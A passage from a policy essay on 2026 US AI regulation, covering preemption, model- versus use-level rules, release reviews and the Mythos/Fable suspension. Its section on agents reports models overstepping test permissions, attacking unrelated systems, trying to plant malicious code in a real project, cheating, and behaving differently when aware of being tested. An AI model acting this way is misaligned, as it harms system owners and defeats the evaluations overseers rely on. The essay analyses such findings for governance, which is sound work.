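The draft's boundary is least clear when a developer continues to train a model after launch, because development means work on a model before "its" deployment. If the updated model is still the same model, the new training happens after deployment and a state could regulate it. If the update creates a new model, the training happens before that version's deployment and a state could not. The definition of a model as a set of parameter values favours the second interpretation, since further training changes those values. Under that interpretation, a developer that updated its hosted model every week could keep all its training beyond the reach of state model rules.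 The first interpretation also has an odd result, because a state could regulate training in the month after launch but not in the month before it.

### What changed in the FRONTIER Act

The sponsors then divided the draft into separate bills. Eleven of them, carrying most of the package, cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules went into another bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of those above it in the table.

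| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report at or before release; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a risk framework; undergo a yearly audit; register with the Commerce Department; report regularly on risks from internal use |
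| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verification organization to assess whether precautions are adequate, at least every six months |

Under the bill's standard for adequate precautions, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risks. An assessor cannot estimate either without considering what people will do with the model. The bill does not make developers pass a government test before release, but the White House created a voluntary testing scheme by executive order in June.

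The bill also abandons the general line between development and use. Its preemption clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive.

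This makes most of the hard cases easier. Rules on biased hiring software or watermarks fall outside all three subjects, and the bill expressly preserves state laws that protect minors from AI. AB 2013 would probably survive too, since the training-data summaries it requires are not specifically about catastrophic risk. For a state's rules on continued training, the subject would matter more than the timing.

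The federal duty to report incidents applies only to frontier developers, but the new clause protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, and its third subject includes safety incidents involving any "AI model". Read literally, the clause could stop a state from requiring a small developer of medical AI to report a failed safeguard, even though the federal law would not require a report either. But the subject's heading refers to "frontier AI", which gives courts a reason to read that subject more narrowly.

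The version of the bill introduced in July also drops the June draft's three-year limit. Its preemption would be narrower than the draft's but would last until Congress changed it. Some people discussing the bill have missed this change. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah lawmaker, criticised the bill's three-year preemption at a Washington event on 1 December.

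Even that narrower version may not last. On 19 November, Trahan proposed turning the clause into "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text had not appeared by late November. Much would depend on who decides whether a state law is "more protective", because the answer is not obvious when, for example, one law has a shorter reporting deadline and the other has stricter audits.

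Neither the June draft nor the FRONTIER Act is law. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins in January. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That probably makes broad preemption less likely, since the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). States are still pursuing their own bills. The White House helped defeat a Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports earlier this year, but Fiefia plans to reintroduce it.

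### Effects in both directions

Rules on developing AI also affect how it is used, and rules on using it affect how it is developed, even when the law separates the authority to make them. A state that regulates only chatbot operators gives them a reason to choose models that make compliance easier. A developer that wants their business may then change how it trains its models, without any order from the state.

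Regulating models can also affect how they are used, most directly through the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and could limit the order to particular users, purposes or means of access. For instance, the Secretary might make a developer stop offering a hosted model for certain kinds of biological research while other customers kept using it. Laboratories doing that research would lose access even if they had broken no rule. Such an order would have much less effect on copies of an open-weight model that laboratories had already downloaded.

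A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding of imminent risk. Under the U.S. House bill, the Secretary could use this power only if there were a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or a model escaping human control. The Secretary could not use it to stop a retail chain from unfairly rejecting applicants, however many were affected.

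## Whether danger lies in the model or in its use

Dividing authority between models and uses makes most sense if the dangers divide the same way. Researchers were arguing about this before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Some think nearly all the danger comes from what people do with a model, so a regulator of models is regulating the wrong thing. Others think certain dangers come with the model, whatever anyone builds on it.

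### The argument from context

The case against relying on model-level rules has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a model causes harm depends on the context in which someone uses it.
2. Nobody can foresee that context by testing the model.
3. Rules about models therefore cannot govern the harm.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known defence of the premise about context in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay for the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is a phishing email, which may only remind someone of a deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the model never sees, so a developer could rule out phishing only by stopping the model from writing emails at all. Similarly, a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add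 the misleading framing afterwards.

Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, focused on testing. In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (Engler, 2022), written while the EU was considering duties for general-purpose models, he objected that one language model might search legal documents, write advertisements and grade essays. A developer can improve such a model in general, but can't guarantee that it will be accurate and unbiased in each job, or judge whether a particular product should exist.

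*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of why such tests mislead. Testing is fairly straightforward for an AI system that does one job. If a system predicts which borrowers will default, evaluators can hold back some past loans, ask for predictions and count the errors. They know what to measure and what inputs to expect, and another team can repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no single job, so evaluators use benchmarks of broad abilities such as reasoning, and these benchmarks often have little in common with real work. Downstream firms then fine-tune and prompt the model, which can change its behaviour.

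Others reach the same conclusion from concerns about liability or competition. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2024), compares model developers to the makers of web browsers and calculators, who cannot ensure that nobody misuses their products. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that rules on building models would favour large companies over small ones. The firm invests in AI start-ups, so it has a commercial interest in how AI is regulated.

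The conclusion follows only if a model-level rule has to separate good uses from bad ones in advance, but the conclusion's own defenders propose rules that work differently. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, because judging an account by hundreds of past queries is easier than judging each query as it arrives. Engler would make developers give the model itself, with documentation, to firms that build products for hiring, medicine and other high-risk purposes. Those firms could then test the finished product and take full responsibility for it. This is a model-level measure because it puts a duty on developers, though Engler admits that it would do nothing to stop malicious use and might make it slightly worse.

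### The argument for acting upstream

The opposing argument is that some dangerous capabilities carry over into every product built on a model. Since there are few developers and many deployers, regulating a model once at the developer takes less work than regulating each deployer, and it happens before anyone is hurt.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was the first full statement of the view that danger lies in the model. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper starts from the possibility that a model has a dangerous capability its developer hasn't noticed, which any user may discover once the model is on general release. Rules for hospitals and power stations bind those organisations but do little to restrain criminals, and safeguards trained into a model do not always stop determined users. By the time someone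 discovers the capability, it may also be too late to withdraw the model. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them online.

These authors also accept that harm can depend almost entirely on context that a developer cannot see. The two sides therefore largely agree about the role of context, and disagree mainly about what a regulator can still do.

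A later defence, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, puts more weight on who can fix a problem. A developer can change the training data or teach a model to refuse harmful requests, while the customer of a finished system usually can't. The paper adds, more speculatively, that if much of the economy runs on a handful of models, the effects of one fault could spread as widely as those of a large bank's failure. It calls for model-level rules to complement rules on use. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes a similar division, in which frontier rules cover harms that only the most advanced models can cause and sector regulators handle what they know best.

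In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan support part of this argument but reject its usual remedy. They count only five to ten firms in the United States that build the most advanced systems. They argue that users can rarely detect a dangerous tendency that arose in training and may be its victims, for instance if a model blackmails the person using it. But they also point to dangers outside any one model, such as a stolen algorithm or sabotage by an employee. They would regulate the developer as a company, including its security and internal procedures.

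The upstream argument also has weak points. Acting at the developer imposes little burden only if the fix doesn't block a lot of legitimate work, and it can address a danger early only if tests reveal that danger before release. The number of developers may not stay small, since Anderljung and colleagues found that others commonly reproduced or improved on new results within one or two years.

Cullen O'Keefe, one of their co-authors, replied directly to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. His position is sensible, but it leaves open which harms should be addressed in the model and which elsewhere.

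### Help with a biological weapon

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that information on making pathogens was already online, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cultures safely and spreading the pathogen. They also argued that an attacker would mostly ask about ordinary biology, so a model that could never help an attacker would have to refuse bioengineers too.

The point about information has weakened since then. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had studied more than 30 of them by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the models' knowledge of chemistry and biology had gone well beyond PhD level. Agents with search and code tools could also increasingly assist with, or even automate, parts of biological design.

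The point about laboratory work has held up better. Wang and colleagues describe a "risk chain" that runs from a person's intention through a biological design to a living pathogen and its release. AI may shorten the early steps, but the later ones still require materials, equipment and skill. A rule that makes suppliers screen orders for hazardous material can stop an attack regardless of which model the attacker used.

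The premise about context is mostly true here, since a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask identical questions. But the premise about testing fails, because evaluators can measure how much a model could help a novice without knowing who will ask. Any product built on the model will have the same ability unless the product blocks it. Rules on use also do little to deter an attacker who is already planning a far more serious crime than breaking them.

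Wang and colleagues generally want regulators to target uses, but they make an exception for cases like this. They accept rules on the technology itself as a last resort, if rules on conduct are impractical, the risk is severe and plausible, and the rules would do more good than harm. They consider catastrophic harm a reason to act in advance, and biosecurity a possible case. Whether a particular restriction meets the last condition depends largely on how much legitimate research it would block.

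### Biased CV screening

The premise of the upstream argument is false for biased hiring, because a model does not carry a fixed amount of bias into every product. The amount depends on the choice of model, as the experiment with fourteen models showed, but also on the screening firm's instructions and the retail chain's cut-off.

The people responsible are also easy to find. A retail chain has an address and a legal department, and discrimination law already applies to it. Waiting for evidence is less dangerous than it would be for an irreversible harm such as a pandemic, because a court can compensate a rejected applicant.

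Ball and Ramakrishnan's best reply is about the cost of compliance. They describe HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI systems with a material effect on people's access to jobs, loans and other services. It defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a vacancy on social media or draft the job description with a language model. Their example is a small business, which they acknowledge the bill exempted, but the point holds for larger ones. The problem is real, though much of it comes from the bill's definition. A rule covering only tools that rank or reject applicants would exempt most of those employers.

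The argument from context is therefore mostly right about hiring, but model-level rules could still be useful. A developer that ran a hiring test could find a large racial gap and correct it before any screening firm bought access. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that their argument applies less strongly to bias than to deliberate misuse.

### An agent that exceeds its permissions

AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). All five sometimes went outside the limits of the task, for example by working around network restrictions or attacking unrelated systems. More capable models did not do this more often, and AISI concluded that the behaviour had more to do with how developers had trained each model than with its capability.

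In the most serious case, that July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried during a test to get malicious code into a real open-source project. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in other developers' models.

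This case undermines the premise about context. In the phishing example, the model lacks the fact it would need to identify the harm, whereas Mythos 5 could identify the harm when asked and attacked anyway. Its behaviour therefore looks like a property of the model, and one that few deployers could detect before giving an agent access to their systems.

The context in which a model runs still affects how much damage it does. *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, a journalist's account of the summer's incidents in Obsolete, reports that a testing contractor accidentally gave Anthropic's and OpenAI's models internet access, and that AISI's own test ran with internet access and without adequate real-time monitoring. An agent that can't reach outside systems can't attack them. The upstream argument is stronger here than in hiring, but a deployer who gives an agent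 more access than it needs is still at fault.

### What it costs to block a harm in the model

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions to their rule, including child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They originally listed intimate images made without consent too, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person pictured consented. They still think developers are right to block all nude images, because the drawbacks are acceptable.

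That correction suggests a second way to sort harms, by how much else a block in the model would prevent. A harm that depends heavily on context may still be worth blocking if the block prevents little else. The harms compare as follows.

| Harm | What depends on context | What a block in the model would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Agent exceeding its permissions | What the agent can reach, and so how much damage it does | Little, if the limits are clear |
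| Intimate images without consent | Whether the person agreed | All nude images, including consensual ones |
| Help with a biological weapon | Who is asking, and whether they have a laboratory | Some legitimate biological research |
| Phishing | What the link or attachment contains | Most email writing |
| Biased CV screening | The vacancy, instructions, cut-off and human review | The product itself, if the model refuses to rank people |

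Some restrictions can be made to interfere less with legitimate use. If developers could verify that a user works for a recognised laboratory, for instance, they could block biological help for everyone else while hindering much less legitimate research. Training a model to rank applicants more fairly would also preserve more legitimate use than making it refuse, but someone would have to check the result in the finished product.

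### How well tests predict behaviour in use

A model-level rule against agents that overstep depends on tests that can detect the problem before release. Models increasingly recognise these tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Detecting the problem after release is also getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

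When a model recognises a test, the result is distorted only if the model acts differently, and Anthropic's audits looked for signs of that. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

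A small experiment suggests that Claude Fable 5.2 behaves better when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test that tempted models to cheat. When peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers only one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

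OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found the opposite effect when they compared six models' scores on a test of respecting warnings with the models' behaviour in similar real cases, drawn from anonymised logs of OpenAI's coding tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

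How the models interpreted the test's purpose seems to explain the result. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they identified it as a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. In the second case, they presumably treated the warning as one of those instructions. The researchers caution that they matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models is a small sample.

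According to OpenAI, models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use. A regulator could therefore put some trust in a test's ranking of models, but much less in a rule that allows release if a model misbehaves in under, say, 5% of test cases, because the rate in real use could be higher or lower.

Capability tests have a different weakness. A model that completes a dangerous task under test conditions can clearly do it, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a user with better tools or a cleverer prompt may still succeed. Anderljung and colleagues describe users finding abilities and faults in models long after release.

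Checking test scores against real behaviour, as Hsu and Arnesen did, requires records of use that outside evaluators rarely have. The EU's AI Office could request them from a developer, but the developer of an open-weight model normally has none.

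## Permitting, delaying and restricting a release

Release is the only one of the four deployment decisions that a regulator of models might make itself. The strongest power it could have is a veto, which would let it keep a model off the market altogether. A US Senate bill proposed one in 2024. According to the bill's entry in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have created a federal office to review models for national security risks and banned the deployment of risky ones. Congress never passed the bill.

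Other powers are weaker. Under a waiting period, a developer must hold its model back for a fixed time, usually so that officials can test it, but may then release it regardless of the results. Staged access gives some users the model before others, such as hospitals' security teams before the general public. A continuing condition still applies after release. For example, the developer might have to keep a particular filter working or lose its permission.

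If a developer needs a licence to release a model, an agency that never finishes its review in effect blocks the release, but if the developer only has to wait for a set period, the release can go ahead without the agency's decision.

### A voluntary review

President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 compels developers to do nothing. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process works as follows:

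1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar work. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
3. If the model does qualify, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
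4. The developer and the government can work together to choose the partners that get early access.

Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* places the 30 days before public release, but under the order's wording they come earlier, before any other trusted partner has the model. The order does not specify what should happen if the tests go badly, and it states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or permit.

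An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for the review. Trump called off a signing ceremony in May, saying he did not like parts of the order. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, welcomed the shorter period because developers could run the review alongside their other preparations "without delaying new model releases". He also expected the review to apply only to models with a marked improvement in cyber capabilities, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). If Sacks is right, the order does not create a waiting period in practice.

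The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the details. The White House announced that they had met the deadline, but it would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how capable a model must be to qualify, or what the government expects of a developer whose model does badly.

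A voluntary process can still be hard to refuse. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray considers the order voluntary in form but points to the weight of the institutions it creates, including the NSA's classified tests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already testing models under voluntary agreements with five developers. In May, the advocacy group ARI had proposed a much stronger incentive, denying government contracts to developers whose models failed a review (CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*), but the order did not adopt it.

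Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use their role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued to overturn the label.

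### Two bills with compulsory tests

The American AI Security Act would make a review compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first releasing it or deploying it after a substantial modification. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

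New Jersey 101.5's *NSA would assess powerful AI models under new national security legislation* reports that the review would last 30 days and that the government could extend it once by another 30. The developer could then generally deploy the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway.

How close this comes to a veto depends on what the NSA is allowed to recommend. Most developers could follow a recommendation to block certain requests. But a recommendation to wait until nobody can bypass the safeguards would keep the model off the market indefinitely, because no developer knows how to make safeguards that secure.

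The exception for missed deadlines protects developers from an agency that never replies. But it could also let a model reach the public unreviewed because the NSA had too few specialists, or because three developers submitted models in the same week. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers, which makes the NSA's capacity more important.

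An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would instead bar anyone from deploying certain AI systems unless their developers meet federal testing and disclosure duties. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California also uses. Their developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

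However, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets no standard that a model must meet before release. The department would give each developer a report on the risks it found, but a developer that had cooperated fully could release its model even if the report identified serious risks. The bill also sets no deadline for the tests, so it is unclear whether a developer could release its model while waiting for the report. The programme's main purpose is to inform Congress. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing requirements.

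The two bills also address different dangers. A model that ranked job applicants unfairly could pass the NSA's review without anyone mentioning the problem. The Hawley-Blumenthal tests also cover significant harm to civil liberties and labour markets, so the unfair ranking might appear in a report, but the department could not require a fix. Like the FRONTIER Act, both bills lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

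### Choosing between users

A single decision to permit or block a model's release applies equally to everyone who wants the model. Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in software, and three groups want it. In invented units, security teams would gain 100 from it and cause 5 units of harm through mistakes, ordinary software firms would gain 60 and cause 20 through carelessness, and criminals would gain 5 and cause 200.

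If the developer releases the model to everyone, the benefits come to 165 and the harms to 225, a net loss of 60. If the regulator refuses the release, the result is 0, which is better than full release. Giving access to only the first two groups would be much better than either, with a net gain of 135.

That result depends on telling the groups apart, and criminals can claim to be a software firm. If the regulator and the developer can't check, they must again choose between releasing the model to everyone, for a net result of −60, and refusing release, for 0. An imperfect check can still be worth having. If it admitted every legitimate user and half of the criminals, the net result would be 37.5. A check that admitted every legitimate user would beat refusal if it kept out more than about 31% of the criminals. These figures assume that harm falls in proportion to the number of criminals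 excluded, but the most capable criminals, who do the most damage, are probably also the best at getting past a check.

The developer can also change what it offers by adding safeguards. Suppose that these remove 80% of the harm each group causes. Security teams lose half of their benefit, because their work looks a lot like an attack, and the other groups lose a tenth of theirs.

| Who gets what | Benefit | Harm | Net result |
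|---|---|---|---|
| Full model for everyone | 165 | 225 | −60 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full model for security teams and software firms only | 160 | 25 | 135 |
| Safeguarded model for everyone | 108.5 | 45 | 63.5 |
| Full model for security teams, safeguarded model for everyone else | 158.5 | 49 | 109.5 |

The two-version arrangement comes close to the best result and only requires the developer to recognise security teams. That is easier than recognising criminals, because a hospital's security team can prove who it is.

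Staged access can also improve the outcome of a later full release. If the security teams used their head start to fix enough software to halve the harm criminals could do, the full release would produce a net gain of 40 instead of a net loss of 60. A plain waiting period would not have this effect unless someone used the time to fix the software.

In each of these cases, the condition limits who gets the model or which version they get. A developer usually knows which organisations have accounts and which cloud service they connect through, so a regulator can name both in advance. Purposes are harder to control because they emerge later, in individual requests that may look the same from a defender and an attacker. A condition that allows only defensive use depends on the developer's monitoring and the customers' honesty. Limiting who gets access is a rough substitute for limiting use, but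 it can fail if the developer hands over the weights, as Meta did with LLaMA.

### Who decided what with Mythos and Fable

Anthropic used staged access for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In June it released a newer model in two versions: Claude Fable 5 for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small number of partners.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who decided |
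|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview goes only to selected partners | Anthropic |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Foreign nationals lose access to both models | Commerce Department |
| 12 June | All other users lose access as well | Anthropic, because it could not check nationality |
| 26 June | Listed organisations can use Mythos 5 again | Commerce Department |
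| 30 June | The restrictions end, with conditions | Commerce Department, after commitments from Anthropic |

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from general release without a regulator requiring it to. In the model's system card, it attributes the decision to the model's large increase in capabilities. It instead offered the model to organisations that would use it to find and fix security flaws, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic set the price, provided access through its own service and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and committed $100 million in usage credits. According to a company statement quoted on Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic plans to develop better safeguards, test them on a less dangerous model, and eventually release models of this class widely.

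The government was interested in Mythos, but its interest did not amount to approval of the original restriction or of the wider access that followed. The White House chief of staff met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April, and the administration wanted more federal agencies to have the model so that they could test their own networks. Business Standard reports that Anthropic announced access for 150 more organisations on 2 June, the day Trump signed his order.

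The June release resembled the two-version arrangement in the example. Anthropic says Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The company had initially considered Mythos too dangerous to release (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI and several private organisations tried to break Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), they found no "universal jailbreak", meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. The release came only a week after the order, while agencies were still designing the framework.

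The government's intervention three days later was compulsory. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties (The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Nationality was also a poor way to identify attackers, because the restriction covered many harmless foreigners and no American criminals.

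The June order did not prevent any of this. Its licensing clause says only that its own section does not create a licence, and Lutnick relied on export control law instead. It is uncertain whether that law reaches so far. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes two of the department's positions as new: that an AI model is itself an item subject to export law, and that giving someone access to a model counts as an export. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls export controls a blunt tool, since a model's weights can stay in the United States while people use it from anywhere. The policy analyst Joseph Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, is more concerned about the process, because decisions made case by case through letters can start to work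 like a general rule before anyone outside government has had a chance to comment.

The technical grounds for the suspension look weak, although most of the evidence comes from Anthropic. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Lutnick's letter gave no detailed reasons. Hoefer also mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but that report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension took a useful product away from customers while attackers could get the same help from other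 models.

The government's role grew over the following two weeks. Lutnick's letter of 26 June let certain partners use Mythos 5, so the Commerce Department now helped decide who had access. On the same day, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request and shared their names with officials. It described this as a short-term step. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports the request. OpenAI may have had no legal duty to agree, but it had just seen the department restrict a competitor's models.

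The restrictions on Fable 5 ended on the condition that Anthropic keep its promises to look for security risks, report malicious use to the government and cooperate on security for future models. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that the department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so part of the burden of restoring access falls on software developers.

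Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on clear rules and technical evidence. The American AI Security Act would provide some of that, and would at least give a developer a deadline, which Lutnick's first letter did not.

### Use before release

A rule that applies only from release may not cover the developer's own use of a model. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines "deploy" as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore let thousands of its own staff and agents use an untested model without breaking the ban. It could probably also sell software the model wrote, because customers would not get access to the model itself.

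The bill's duty to take part in testing goes further, since it applies to anyone who takes steps to start a training run of the required size. The Department of Energy could therefore ask for the weights of a model that its developer never intended to release, but the bill would give it no power to stop the developer from using the model. The June order's 30-day period also depends on a planned release to other partners.

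A model can cause harm during this stage, as the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic showed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports another incident at Meta. Longer reviews could increase the risk. During a 60-day NSA review, a developer's staff might keep using the model every day, including to build its successor, while outside security teams had no chance to prepare for it.

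Lutnick's letter did apply to internal use at Anthropic, because US export law can treat giving technology to a foreign national as an export even if that person works in the United States. But the letter did not restrict Anthropic's American employees. Export law is an odd way to regulate internal use, since the danger of a model escaping a test environment has little to do with the nationality of the person running the test.

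Other proposals base intervention on the danger a model poses. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress) defines catastrophic risk to include risks from a developer's development, storage and use of a model, as well as from its deployment. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members proposed in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading developers to slow or shut down models it considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill would also require developers to build the technical means to comply. An order to slow or shut down a model could in principle apply even if only the developer's employees were using it.

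For now, oversight of this stage depends largely on what developers have agreed to. On 29 September, leaders of six companies signed a White House accord that calls for monitoring during training, outside audits and supervision by a board committee. It creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Amodei had already proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and New Jersey 101.5 reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made the same commitment. Evaluators with that access could watch how a company used a model before release but would have no legal power to stop it.

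## Compute thresholds and the firms that modify a model

A regulator of models has power only over firms that the law counts as developers of a covered model. Most such laws identify those firms by the number of arithmetic operations they used in training, partly because a developer can estimate that number before training starts. The threshold therefore determines whether the regulator has power over a firm that retrains or builds on someone else's model.

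### Two lines in European law

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the lower of the EU's two thresholds at 10^23 operations. A model that exceeds it and can generate language, or turn text into images or video, normally counts as a general-purpose model. The AI Act sets the higher threshold at 10^25. It presumes that a model above this threshold matches the most advanced models and poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The lower figure was still current in July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

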